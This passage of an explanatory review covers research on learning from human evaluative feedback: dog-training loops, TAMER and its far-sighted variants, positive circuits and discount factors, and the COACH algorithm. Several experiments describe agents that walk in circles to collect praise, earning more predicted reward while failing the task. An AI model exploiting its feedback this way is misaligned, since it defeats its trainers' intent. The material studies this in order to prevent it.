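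The longer version is the weakest part of the case for communication. Rewards for correct steps declined steadily in both versions, and after enough good days the feedback no longer reliably rewarded this loop. Ho and colleagues reply that the rewards for intermediate steps remained well above zero, that other loops may still have yielded a net reward, and that someone deliberately removing incentives could easily have made the total negative. The reply is reasonable, but the simplest signalling model doesn't predict the decline either, because a correct step is just as correct on day 12 as on day 3. The decline is closer to what the advantage reading predicts, since a correct step by a dog that always gets it right is no improvement on its usual behaviour.

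### When the dog exploits the loop

The third set of experiments gave trainers a chance to discover their mistake by having them train a learner that actually responded to feedback. Each of the three studies had 180 participants. Of the six types of learner, four were reward-maximising and two were action-signalling. Two of the reward-maximising types were model-free, so they learned the value of actions by trial and error. The other two were model-based, so they knew the map and could plan a route to the most reward. Training lasted ten game days, with up to ten steps a day.

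Earlier tests with simulated teachers showed that all six types of learner could be taught in that time. One simulated teacher punished the learner for entering the garden or walking backward and gave it a large reward for reaching the house along the path. This teacher succeeded with every type. Another, which rewarded each correct step, succeeded mainly with the action-signalling learners.

Human teachers got results like those of the second simulated teacher. They taught the dog to stay on the path in all conditions, but only the action-signalling dogs reliably went into the house. The reward-maximising dogs tended to walk around collecting praise. Dogs that were better at maximising reward were generally harder to train. The model-free dogs did somewhat better in the first study only because they often got stuck on the first rewarding route they found.

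People did not cut their rewards for learners that exploited them. In the first study, the average reward for a correct intermediate step was almost the same for both kinds of learner (a difference of 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1). The model-based dogs, which exploited rewards most effectively, received slightly more than the model-free ones. The second study removed the random moves that the dogs made 20% of the time, in case these had hidden what the dogs had learned. The third replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet. Trainers in both studies still did not reduce their rewards for the exploiting learners.

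### The case for treating social feedback differently

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that feedback of this kind is the better way to teach. Their argument is normative, concerning how a learner should use feedback from a person who already knows something about the world.

An animal foraging alone has to work out which actions lead to food. It finds honey rewarding by nature, and learns the value of a path from finding honey at the end. A teacher may already know the path, so the learner can skip most of this work by treating praise as information about the value of a step. Ho and colleagues call praise used this way "value feedback", as opposed to "reward feedback", where the learner treats the praise itself as a reward to collect.

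The first advantage is that the learner retains what she learned after the teacher leaves. Suppose a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she shares to get praise, she should stop once he is not there to give it. But if she takes the praise as evidence that sharing leads to good outcomes, she has no reason to change her mind when the praise stops. She may also come to enjoy sharing for its own sake, which the researchers call "reward update".

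Value feedback also lets a learner infer the value of actions that nobody has judged. A toddler climbs onto a chair, from which he could reach the counter and a shiny object that his mother knows is a knife, and she scolds him for climbing. If the scolding reflects the value of climbing, it also reflects what climbing leads to, so he can infer that he should leave the counter and the knife alone. He can infer this because the value of each step in a plan depends on the value of the next, as in the Bellman equations. Rewards don't constrain one another in this way. For example, someone with lactose intolerance can enjoy the taste of ice cream and feel sick afterwards without inconsistency.

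The third advantage is that the learner has no incentive to repeat positive circuits, which are loops of actions that earn net reward. A pigeon that gets food for each step toward a button has a reason to step back and approach again. The trainer has to plan carefully to block every such loop with punishments, and larger tasks require more planning. A learner that takes the food to mean "this step is valuable" gains nothing by repeating the loop.

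These benefits depend on learners who can recognise which rewards are meant as teaching and infer the goals behind them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have rarely tested these abilities with evaluative feedback, and their own evidence comes mostly from studies of how children imitate. The argument about withdrawal also assumes that silence carries no information, but a daughter whose father always praised her for sharing might wonder why he has stopped. Loftin and colleagues' trainers had habits that could make silence a sign of approval or disapproval.

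The 2017 and 2019 papers also describe slightly different signals. In the 2017 paper, feedback is about the value of an action, which is close to the expected-return reading. In the 2019 paper, it marks an action as correct or incorrect relative to a target policy. In both accounts feedback is communication and the learner should not add the signals up, but a designer who wanted to use the size of the signal would have to choose between them.

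### Does it matter whether people think they are teaching?

If feedback is a comment on behaviour, people should give much the same feedback when nobody is learning from it, whereas if it is an incentive, they have no reason to reward a recording. *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment that bears on this, although it had a different purpose. The researchers suspected that people who knew they were teaching would stop giving feedback once the agent was reasonably good, and that a designer might have to deceive them to get more.

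University students watched a TAMER agent play Tetris and pressed keys to approve or disapprove of its moves. The researchers told 27 of them that the agent was learning from their feedback, and told another 30 that they were critiquing a recording of a learning agent. The two groups did not differ detectably in how often they gave feedback or in how well the resulting agents played. Bayes factors favoured "no difference" over the alternatives by 4.67 to 1 for frequency and 4.28 to 1 for performance, which is better evidence of similarity than a non-significant test alone.

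This only loosely fits the idea of feedback as comment. The comparison covered the frequency of feedback and the quality of the trained agent, so the two groups could have judged individual moves differently in ways that TAMER averaged out. The critics also knew that the recording showed an agent learning, so they may have judged it as a teacher would.

A second experiment tested whether an agent could get more feedback by misbehaving. One group of 19 people trained an agent that always took the action it predicted the trainer would like best. Another group of 30 trained an agent that chose worse actions when the trainer's feedback became less frequent. In a third group, also of 30, the agent misbehaved just as much, but in response to a different trainer's feedback.

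Across all trainers, misbehaviour did not significantly change how often people gave feedback, and the agents that misbehaved learned to play worse. Knox and colleagues then looked only at the 36 people who had trained their agents fairly well, since misbehaviour is hard to notice in an agent that always plays badly. In this subset, the agents that reacted to their own trainer received the most feedback, but the difference from the well-behaved agents was marginally significant (p < 0.1). They conclude that lowering the quality of actions can increase feedback. This is better treated as a hypothesis, because the result is weak and comes from a subset chosen after the main comparison found no significant difference.

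### What the loops can and cannot establish

The dog experiments are strong evidence against one of the five readings, that people's feedback is a reward to be summed. If it were, the sums should favour the behaviour people wanted, but for most people in the first experiment they didn't. The experiments don't rule out the other four readings, because those are compatible with people praising each step in a loop.

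The expected-return reading still fits some of the details fairly well. Suppose the only reward in the garden task is +1 for entering the house, and γ is 0.9. The four correct steps have action values of 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A step back from the second path tile to the start is worth about 0.66, since the dog can turn round and go home. A trainer who reported these values would reward every step on the path in either direction, as sixteen of the 39 people did. A trainer who labelled actions as right or wrong would punish the step back. Ho and colleagues offer other explanations for this pattern, such as trainers teaching "stay on the path" first and the full route later, but their experiments were not designed to decide between these explanations.

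People's intentions are also harder to infer from what their feedback would teach. Ho and colleagues point out that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create positive circuits by mistake. An engineer who writes a reward function certainly intends it to be maximised, so a positive circuit in it shows only that the engineer failed to foresee the consequences. The dog trainers could have made the same error. The best evidence that they didn't is that they kept rewarding intermediate steps while watching the dog walk in circles, but someone who saw the dog failing and couldn't work out why might have done the same.

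An agent that adds up people's feedback over a long horizon is likely to learn the wrong thing, whether people are commenting on purpose or are bad at designing incentives. Which explanation is right therefore matters less to the agent's designer than to a psychologist. It matters more if the designer hopes to fix the problem by giving people better instructions, because a mistake about consequences may be easier to correct than a settled way of communicating.

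In all the dog experiments, trainers knew that the learner would learn from them but were not told how it would use their feedback. They may have assumed that a dog or a child would understand what they meant. The results could therefore reflect people's default assumptions about familiar learners rather than a fixed meaning of praise. Sophie's trainers changed their strategy as they came to understand her, which suggests that such assumptions can shift.

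There is little other evidence on how instructions affect feedback. Knox and colleagues told trainers in one experiment to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move, and in a later one to press it if they felt reward or punishment was necessary. Trainers gave less feedback with the second wording, but nobody checked whether the wording also changed what they meant by their feedback.

Ho and colleagues leave open whether some contexts could lead people to treat a learner as a pure reward maximiser. Researchers could test this directly by telling half of the trainers that the dog adds up its treats, showing those trainers a dog circling the garden to collect more, and then measuring whether they stop rewarding the intermediate steps.

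## Should an agent add up human rewards over time?

The dogs in Ho and colleagues' garden task walked in circles because they added up praise. A designer can prevent this by setting the discount factor, γ, to 0, as in TAMER. Knox and Stone later compared TAMER with agents that look further ahead and found that the best discount factor depended on whether the task ends when the agent reaches its goal and on how thoroughly the agent can plan.

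### How TAMER learns

TAMER divides each key press among recent actions, updates a model that predicts the trainer's feedback, and picks the action with the highest prediction.

When a key press arrives, the agent doesn't know which action the trainer was responding to. Knox and Stone therefore specify a probability density p(x) for the delay x between an action and the trainer's response. If an action began t₂ seconds before the press and ended t₁ seconds before it, its share of the credit is

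c = ∫ p(x) dx, from x = t₁ to x = t₂

Each action's share of the credit is the probability that the trainer was responding to it, and the shares add up to 1. Knox and colleagues suggest taking the shape of the delay distribution p from a psychology experiment in which people searched a display and pressed a button, since watching an agent and judging it is a similar task. In Mountain Car, steps last 0.15 seconds and every delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds is equally likely. A press at the end of a step therefore gives that step no credit, the step before it 0.25, and the two before that 0.375 each.

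The model is usually linear. It describes each state and action by a list of numbers f(s, a), called features, and predicts the feedback as a weighted sum of them, Ĥ(s, a) = w · f(s, a). After a press of size h, the algorithm averages the features of the recent actions, using their credit as weights, to get f̄. It then corrects the model:

error = h − w · f̄

w ← w + α × error × f̄

Here α is a small step size. If the model predicted 0.3 and the trainer gave +1, the error is 0.7, and the update raises the predictions for the actions that share the credit. Each correction slightly overwrites earlier ones, so recent feedback counts for more. This helps if trainers raise their standards over time.

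The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted human reward, Ĥ(s, a). Most reinforcement learning agents also try random actions now and then to discover better ones, but Knox and Stone found this unnecessary in Tetris and Mountain Car. If the agent picks a bad action, the trainer punishes it until the predicted reward for that action drops below that of another, which the agent tries next. This fails if there is a better action the trainer doesn't know about.

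The model has to predict feedback from the action as well as the state. When Knox and colleagues used the state alone, the agent learned almost nothing. To teach such an agent, a trainer would have to rank every state correctly against every other, whereas with a model that includes actions, the best action in each state only has to score higher than the other actions in that state.

With γ = 0, the Bellman equation from the corridor example becomes

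Q∗(s, a) = Ĥ(s, a) + 0 × E[V∗(s′)] = Ĥ(s, a)

so the model of the trainer's feedback is already the action-value function. The agent has nothing left to plan, and the designer can rely on well-tested regression tools.

This works well on several tasks. In Mountain Car, Knox and Stone compared human-trained agents with two versions of a standard algorithm that learned from the reward of −1 per step. Over 20 episodes, the human-trained agents took less total time than either version, although one version caught up after about five episodes. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal also taught several behaviours to a physical robot without changing the algorithm.

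### Why loops become profitable

Other projects that learn from human feedback also discount future reward heavily, though less than TAMER does. When engineers write a reward function by hand, they rarely set the discount factor γ below 0.9. For *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone looked up the discount factors in earlier projects with human feedback, partly by writing to the researchers, and found values between 0.7 and 0.9 in all but one. The exception was Pilarski and colleagues' project, which used a γ of 0.99 to train an agent to control a prosthetic arm. But that agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away was discounted over 200 steps and counted for only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, of its full value.

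No one had pointed out this pattern before. Knox and Stone attributed it to what they called the positive circuits problem, which arises from how trainers tend to give rewards and how those rewards add up.

People tend to reward more than they punish. In Thomaz and Breazeal's study of the kitchen robot Sophie, 69.8% of all signals were positive. Sixteen of the 18 trainers gave more positive than negative signals even in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie generally performed worst. Knox and Stone found the same tendency in their own records of 27 people who had trained Tetris agents and 19 who had trained Mountain Car agents. For 45 of the 46, the positive feedback added up to more than the negative, and for the other one the two were equal. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave more reward than punishment.

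If most feedback is positive, some loop of behaviour probably earns a net reward, as the one through the garden did. A loop that averages r per step and repeats forever has a return of about r/(1 − γ), which is 50 when r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99. An agent that takes 19 steps to a goal and gets +1 for each has a return of about 17.4. The trainer would have to add roughly 39 more points at the goal for the direct route to match the loop's return. At γ = 1 the loop's return grows without limit, so no finite reward at the goal is enough.

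In the corridor, suppose a trainer gives +1 for each step toward the goal and −0.5 for each step away. An agent one step from the goal can finish and collect +1, or it can step away and back forever, gaining a net 0.5 each time.

| Discount factor | Return for stepping into the goal | Return for stepping away and back forever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.11 |
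| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 1 | No limit |

The loop yields a higher return than reaching the goal once γ rises above about 0.82. All of the trainer's signals have the right sign, and their only fault is that the criticism is milder than the praise. Knox and Stone suspect that trainers can't easily avoid this, because giving feedback without creating any profitable loops may be "severely unnatural".

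### When reaching the goal ends the task

Knox and Stone first tested this explanation with existing models of the feedback from the 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on Mountain Car. They used each model as the reward function for a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm, at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent learned for 4,000 episodes, and an episode stopped after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top of the hill.

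At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance over the last 500 episodes, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet all 19 agents collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so they did better on their learning objective while failing at the task. Knox and Stone watched agents from five of the models, and each one kept driving around roughly the same circuit. Many of the agents at γ = 1 had performed well early in training and then deteriorated, presumably once they found a loop.

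One weakness of this experiment is that the feedback came from people training a myopic agent. Someone who sees an agent respond only to immediate reward may learn to praise every good step. A trainer who had watched the car drive in circles might have given different feedback.

The second experiment addressed this by having people train agents that already used the discount factor under test. The agents learned with an algorithm that Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, named VI-TAMER, after value iteration, a standard planning method. It keeps TAMER's credit assignment and regression but replaces the last step. The agent has a map of the task, and it repeatedly goes through every state, setting

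V(s) ← the largest value of Ĥ(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] over the actions a

The agent then takes the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]. As *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, VI-TAMER with γ = 0 is TAMER. In this version, actions that received no feedback also counted as training examples with a label of 0, whereas the original algorithm skipped them.

The task was a 30-cell maze whose shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. The agent moved every 0.8 seconds and updated the whole map about 40 times between moves, so it adapted to new feedback within a few steps. Poor planning is therefore unlikely to cause a failure, which makes the experiment informative about γ.

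Online workers trained the agent, a robot frog looking for water, by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. They knew that rapid presses sent a stronger signal and that the top half of trainers would earn 25% more. Training stopped when the frog had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps.

After exclusions, the groups had 10, 8, 10, 7 and 7 trainers at discount factors (γ) of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. Success became rarer as γ rose. The published significance tests imply that the agent reached the goal all five times for 10 of 10 trainers at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and 1 of 7 at 1. With groups this small, the experiment can't distinguish γ = 0 from γ = 0.7 (p = 0.44), but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006).

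The maze had so few cells that Knox and Stone could also look for positive circuits directly. The feedback of 35 of the 42 trainers (83%) contained at least one, so an agent that maximised the sum at γ = 1 would never have gone to the goal. Half of the trainers who punished more than they rewarded had still created a positive circuit. The seven trainers without one had all given less than 0.63 points of reward per point of punishment.

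In this experiment, the agents that received more praise did worse. At each discount factor, Knox and Stone could identify a ratio of reward to punishment above which every trainer's agent never reached the goal. This threshold was lower at higher discount factors. The result would be strange without the idea of positive circuits.

Trainers also adapted to the agent. Everyone in the γ = 0 group gave mostly positive feedback, but most people in the γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 groups gave mostly negative feedback. Knox and Stone assigned people to the groups at random, so the agents' behaviour is the likely cause of the difference. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that the robot barely responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked.

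If trainers punish a circling agent's wrong steps more while still praising its right ones, this result can be reconciled with Ho and colleagues' finding that people kept rewarding correct steps even when the dog exploited them. That would explain why adaptation made the feedback much more negative without removing most of the loops.

### Sending the agent back to the start

An agent that reaches the goal in these tasks gives up all further reward, which Knox and Stone describe as "exiting a world rich with positive reward". They removed this penalty by making the task continuing, so that it never ends. When the agent reaches the goal, it starts over, and the rewards from the next run count toward the value of finishing the current one.

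In the corridor, this change fixes the problem at γ = 0.99. An agent that always walks toward the goal and then starts again receives +1 on every step, so its return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Stepping away and back forever still has a return of 24.6, so it is no longer the better choice.

If a trainer adds a positive constant c to every reward in a continuing task, the return of every policy rises by the same c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so the best policy stays the same. In an episodic task, which ends, the increase depends on how long the agent takes, so the added reward favours policies that take longer to finish. Even in a continuing task, the best policy can change if the extra reward isn't uniform. For example, a trainer who gives large rewards in one area can still make it worthwhile for the agent to loop there.

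Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 25 people per group, and exclusions reduced the groups to 20, 21, 20, 23 and 23. The decline with γ disappeared, and performance was similar at all discount factors below 1. At 0.99, 19 of 23 agents reached the goal all five times, the highest rate of any group, compared with 14 of 20 at 0.9. At γ = 1, only 12 of 23 did, which makes sense because an endless sum of rewards is infinite for many policies and can't rank them. The difference between 0.99 and 1 was the only one that came close to significance (p = 0.057).

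More praise was also no longer associated with worse performance. At discount factors up to 0.9, the more successful agents had received more positive feedback. Knox and Stone call the result at 0.99 the first successful case of an agent learning from live human reward while giving substantial weight to rewards far in the future.

The two versions of the maze experiment used different people at different times, so the comparison between them was not randomised. A later experiment randomly assigned trainers to both versions of a similar maze and found the same advantage for the continuing task.

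Knox and Stone considered simpler remedies. One is to make every human signal negative, so that the agent learns to finish quickly. This works only if every way of ending the task is a success. If the agent can also end the task by falling into a pit, constant punishment teaches it to end the task in the quickest way, and the trainer can no longer signal which endings are good. Another remedy is to give the agent a fixed positive reward for finishing. The continuing task has a similar effect, but it sets the size of that reward automatically, as the value of starting again.

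### What looking ahead can add

Even if γ = 0 already works, the main reason to use a higher value is that the trainer has to micromanage a myopic agent. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, compare such an agent's choices to the hedonism of pets and young children. Methods that look ahead are easier on the trainer when they work, but harder to design.

With a high γ, a trainer can use feedback to specify only the goal, such as +1 when the agent arrives and 0 otherwise, and leave the agent to work out the route. This takes less teaching, and the feedback remains correct if somebody blocks the usual route, because the goal hasn't moved. The agent could also find a better route than any the trainer knows. A myopic agent given the same feedback would have no guidance until it was one step from the goal.

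People don't necessarily give feedback of this kind. They could equally give +1 for every step they would have taken themselves and −1 for every other step. Such feedback would describe only a policy. Many of Knox and Stone's trainers described their strategy roughly this way. To find out what the agents had learned, Knox and Stone ran two further tests on the agents that had reached the goal five times in the continuing maze.

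In the first test, Knox and Stone placed each agent in ten cells off the shortest route. Agents trained with higher discount factors reached the goal more often, and 18 of the 19 agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99 reached it from all ten cells. They caution that these agents may also have visited more of the cells during training.

An agent that looks ahead could also pass this test by heading for the familiar route, without having learned that the water is the goal. If a person praises every step on the route, the whole route becomes valuable to the agent, so it has a reason to return there from anywhere on the map.

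The second test is harder to pass that way. The researchers blocked the cell two steps before the goal, so the agent needed a new route. At γ = 0.99, 9 of the 19 agents still reached the goal within 100 steps, compared with one of 14 at 0.9, one of 12 at 1, and none at 0 or 0.7. Looking ahead helped, but more than half of the agents at the best setting failed when a single cell changed. Those agents may have been relying on praise for particular steps, as their trainers' descriptions suggest.

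The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes VI-TAMER as a trade-off in which the agent copes better with a changed layout but can exploit generous feedback in ways the trainer didn't intend. This is true of episodic tasks, but in the continuing maze, agents with a discount factor of 0.99 coped better with the changes and were no worse at the original task.

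No experiment here shows an agent surpassing its trainer, a possibility Knox and Stone call a "tantalizing prospect". A maze can't test this when any adult can see the shortest route.

### When the agent cannot plan over the whole map

VI-TAMER updates every state dozens of times between moves, which is feasible for 30 cells but not for a task with millions of states. Practical algorithms concentrate on the states near the agent because it is likely to visit them soon. To see how this affects learning from human feedback, Knox and Stone built a variant called aVI-TAMER, which repeatedly simulates 40-step paths from the agent's current position and updates only the states along them.

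In the continuing maze at γ = 0.99, 22 people trained VI-TAMER agents and 19 trained aVI-TAMER agents, with training extended to ten visits to the goal or 450 steps. Agents that planned over the whole map first reached the goal after a median of 70 steps, compared with 250 for those that planned locally. They were also far more likely to reach it all ten times (p = 0.0001).

Positive feedback seems to be responsible here too, but by a different mechanism. Both algorithms start every state at a value of 0. As the trainer gives praise, states near the agent gain positive values, while distant states stay at 0 because the agent hasn't updated them. Familiar places then look better than unfamiliar ones, so the agent stays nearby and updates them more. The trainer can't correct this by praising steps close to the goal, because the agent never gets there. In maps of the learned values, many distant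 cells are still at exactly 0, which fits this account.

aVI-TAMER also made fewer updates per move, a median of 589 in the continuing maze compared with about 4,800. Knox and Stone doubt that this matters much, because four times as many updates would extend its complete search by less than one step.

The usual way to make an agent explore more is to start with high values everywhere, so that unvisited places look attractive. This is a problem with a human trainer, because an agent that tries to visit every cell will ignore feedback for a long time and may exhaust the trainer's patience. Knox and Stone suggest starting from an estimate of the average reward instead, but they did not test this.

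Making the task continuing helped much less with this kind of planning. A third group of 18 people trained aVI-TAMER in the episodic maze, and their agents did about as well as those in the continuing maze. The continuing agents seemed less likely to get worse after a perfect run (about 37% of 11 did, compared with 78% of 9 episodic agents), but the difference was only marginally significant.

Results were somewhat better in Mountain Car. Using the same 19 feedback models as before, Knox and Stone found that the continuing version improved performance at every γ from 0.3 upward, by as much as 153 steps per episode at 0.99. The best setting was γ = 0.7, where the car reached the top 8.4 steps sooner than at γ = 0, though this difference was not significant. Even with the reset, performance declined above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9, where an agent with a limited planner was giving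 the distant future nearly full weight.

The last experiment added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. Knox and Stone randomly assigned people to train VI-TAMER or aVI-TAMER in either the episodic or the continuing version, all at γ = 0.99, and kept between 14 and 16 people per group. VI-TAMER did best in the continuing version. It was clearly better there than in the episodic version on all three measures: how many agents reached the goal ten times, how many runs they finished and how soon they first succeeded.

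In the episodic version, more aVI-TAMER agents than VI-TAMER agents reached the goal ten times (p = 0.037), even though aVI-TAMER is the weaker planner. Knox and Stone suggest that a poor planner is less likely to find loops that yield net positive reward. If the learning objective is wrong, improving the planner may make the agent's behaviour worse for the trainer. Knox and Stone had also predicted that the pit would increase the benefit of a continuing task for aVI-TAMER, but it did not.

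### Choosing a discount factor

Knox and Stone recommend that if a trainer might want to teach an agent to reach a goal, the agent should either learn myopically or treat the task as continuing. For practical applications they recommend myopic learning, because large tasks require local planning, which causes problems that nobody had solved. For research, they see more promise in far-sighted learning.

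The evidence for this advice comes from Mountain Car and one maze, tested with and without a pit. It is strongest against γ = 1 in tasks that end at a goal, where nearly all the results agreed and the argument about infinite sums doesn't depend on the algorithm. The threshold above which γ is too high is less certain, because it depends on how generous the trainer is and the length of the route. In the corridor, weakening the criticism from −0.5 to −0.2 would lower the threshold from 0.82 to about 0.70.

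Two applications outside these experiments, a prosthetic arm and the chat-room agent Cobot, fit the recommendation. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) lists both as cases where agents had some success by maximising human feedback as reward. Neither task ends at a goal, and both agents discounted future reward heavily.

Setting γ to 0 can also fail. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) compares TAMER with two other algorithms in a simulated grid of 100 cells, where a program supplied the feedback. When the program gave the true one-step reward, TAMER did poorly, but Q-learning, a standard algorithm that adds up rewards, learned to maximise the total. A myopic agent would have the same problem in the corridor, where every step has a reward of −1.

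Myopic learning therefore depends on trainers judging actions by where they lead. Most trainers in these studies appear to have done so. But if a trainer stays silent along the way and presses the key only when the frog reaches the water, the agent would have to look ahead.

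## What if feedback depends on how the learner has been behaving?

Under TAMER's model, a trainer would praise an action equally whether a clumsy or a skilled agent took it. If feedback instead reflects advantage, the skilled agent would get less praise for the same action. James MacGlashan and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by showing people dogs with different histories taking the same action.

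### One step, three histories

Online workers trained a virtual dog on a grid of two rows and five columns. Wang (2020), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*, a thesis by one of the experimenters, gives the layout. The dog started in the bottom row, one cell from the left end. The goal was at the right end of the same row, with two cells of grass in between. Participants had to teach the dog to reach the goal as fast as possible without touching the grass. There were three kinds of dog:

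- A "bad" dog walked straight through the grass, which took three steps.
- A "good" dog went up and around the grass in five steps.
- An "alright" dog first stepped left, away from the goal, and then went around the grass, taking seven steps in all.

The experimenters told each participant which kind of dog they had and showed them an example of its behaviour. The participant then watched three runs and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50, where 0 meant doing nothing. In the first two runs the dog behaved as described. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route, whatever feedback it had received. The experimenters were interested in how participants rated the first step of this third run, which was to the left.

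| Dog's earlier behaviour | Name of condition | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad | Improving | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | Steady | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | Degrading | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

These figures are the same in the published conference version and the earlier preprint. The improving group differed from each of the other two (p < 0.01 after correction for multiple comparisons), but the steady and degrading groups did not differ detectably from each other. So people's feedback on a step depends on what the dog did before.

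The evidence that formerly bad dogs earned actual praise is weaker. It comes from a one-sided test with Z = 1.71, and a two-sided test would give p ≈ 0.09. MacGlashan and colleagues also don't report the number of participants.

The results don't fit the advantage function exactly. A dog that always steps left neither gains nor loses by doing so again, so the step's advantage is 0, but the steady group's mean rating was −18.3. The degrading group should also have given the lowest ratings, but it didn't. Wang suggests that trainers become disappointed when a learner stays at the same level for a long time, and may then punish behaviour they once accepted. Trainers may also have been partly judging the step by the task's standard, since it wastes two moves whichever dog takes it.

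Even the praise in the improving group matches the advantage only under an extra assumption. The advantage of stepping left is calculated as if the dog then went back to its old policy. A bad dog that stepped left and then walked through the grass as usual would have gained nothing and wasted two moves. The step looks like an improvement only to a trainer who believes that the dog will now avoid the grass.

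The experiment leaves other explanations open. The experimenters varied the dog's label and its observed behaviour together, so either could have produced the difference. People who had just watched a dog trample the grass may also have used the slider more generously by contrast, without meaning anything different by their feedback.

A more recent study suggests that people use both standards. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning, and asked how they would help. Some of the 204 answers compared the robot with its own past or expected behaviour ("the robots aim has improved a lot"). Others compared it with the task ("it fails to even touch the box"). The participants gave no live feedback, so the study shows how people think about a learner but not how much each standard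 contributes to a key press.

### Three strategies that follow from advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues take three teaching strategies from behaviour analysis, the field that studies how rewards and punishments change behaviour. With diminishing returns, the trainer praises a good action less as the learner adopts it. With differential feedback, the trainer gives a stronger signal for a larger improvement or decline. With policy shaping, the trainer praises a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punishes it once the learner can do better. This strategy is unrelated to Griffith and colleagues' algorithm of the same name.

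All three strategies follow from the advantage function. Suppose an agent in some state can choose a worst, a middle or a best action, with action values of 0, 6 and 10. It already acts optimally everywhere else and never returns to this state, so these values stay fixed while it learns. Its policy in this state improves from the top row to the bottom:

| Probability of worst, middle, best | V | Advantage of worst | Advantage of middle | Advantage of best |
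| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.8 | −0.8 | +5.2 | +9.2 |
| 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 5.8 | −5.8 | +0.2 | +4.2 |
| 0.05, 0.15, 0.80 | 8.9 | −8.9 | −2.9 | +1.1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 10 | −10 | −4 | 0 |

The best action shows diminishing returns, as its advantage falls from 9.2 to 0. This always happens, because V is the average of the action values weighted by the policy. As the probability of an action approaches 1, V approaches that action's value, so its advantage approaches 0.

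Each row shows differential feedback. The best action always scores 4 points more than the middle one, and the middle one 6 points more than the worst, so the agent can learn from the signal how much each choice matters.

The middle action's advantage falls from +5.2 to −4, turning negative when V rises above 6. A trainer who follows the advantage function would therefore praise the action at first and later punish it, even though neither the task nor the trainer's goal has changed. Wang compares this to school grades, where a B may delight a student who usually gets a C and disappoint one who usually gets an A+.

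Fading praise reduces the trainer's work and removes the need for a separate end to training. Praising partial improvements shows the learner which direction to move in, even when it is far from the best action.

Fading praise is poor evidence that people's feedback follows the advantage function, because tired trainers also give less feedback. The praise for correct steps in Ho and colleagues' dog experiments could have faded for either reason. But some of Hilpert and colleagues' participants said they deliberately stopped intervening once the robot had mastered the task, so fatigue is unlikely to be the only reason feedback fades.

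### How COACH learns from the signal

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (convergent actor-critic by humans) for feedback that depends on how the learner has been behaving. COACH uses the feedback to change the policy directly, whereas TAMER learns to predict the trainer's feedback and picks actions based on those predictions.

Let θ be the numbers that determine the agent's action probabilities π(a | s), and let ρ be the expected return from the start of the task. A standard result, the policy gradient theorem, gives the direction in which to change θ so that ρ rises fastest:

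∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) Qπ(s, a)

Here d(s) is how often the policy visits state s, with later visits discounted. The agent can't compute this sum, but it can sample it by acting, because it meets states and chooses actions with roughly the right frequencies. It divides by π(a | s) so that common actions don't count for more just because they are common. With feedback f and a step size α, the update after each action is

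θ ← θ + α f ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

On average this moves θ along the gradient if f averages Qπ(s, a). It also works if f averages Qπ(s, a) − v(s), where v(s) is any quantity that doesn't depend on the action. The action probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so

Σₐ ∇π(a | s) v(s) = v(s) ∇1 = 0

and v(s) drops out. If v(s) is the state's value, Vπ(s), the feedback is the advantage.

In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy and the critic is a second model that estimates V. After each step the critic computes r + γV(s′) − V(s), which measures how much better the step went than expected. If the critic's estimates of V are right, this number averages to the advantage. A trainer who gives advantage feedback supplies the same quantity, so COACH needs neither a critic nor a reward function.

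COACH therefore converges to a local optimum if the average feedback for each action equals Qπ(s, a) − v(s) under the agent's current policy. Both the expected-return and advantage readings satisfy this condition. Random errors that average zero only slow learning down. A trainer who is equally harsh about every action in a state also does no lasting harm, since the harshness is part of v(s). The steady group's −18.3 might be an offset of this kind, but we can't tell because the experiment measured feedback on only one action. A trainer who consistently misjudges a particular action does violate the condition.

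In the three-action example, suppose the agent keeps a preference score for each action and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to add up to 1. The average change in an action's score is then α times its probability times its advantage. For the second row of the table, this gives −0.58α for the worst action, +0.16α for the middle one and +0.42α for the best. Adding 100 to every signal would leave these averages unchanged but make single updates much noisier.

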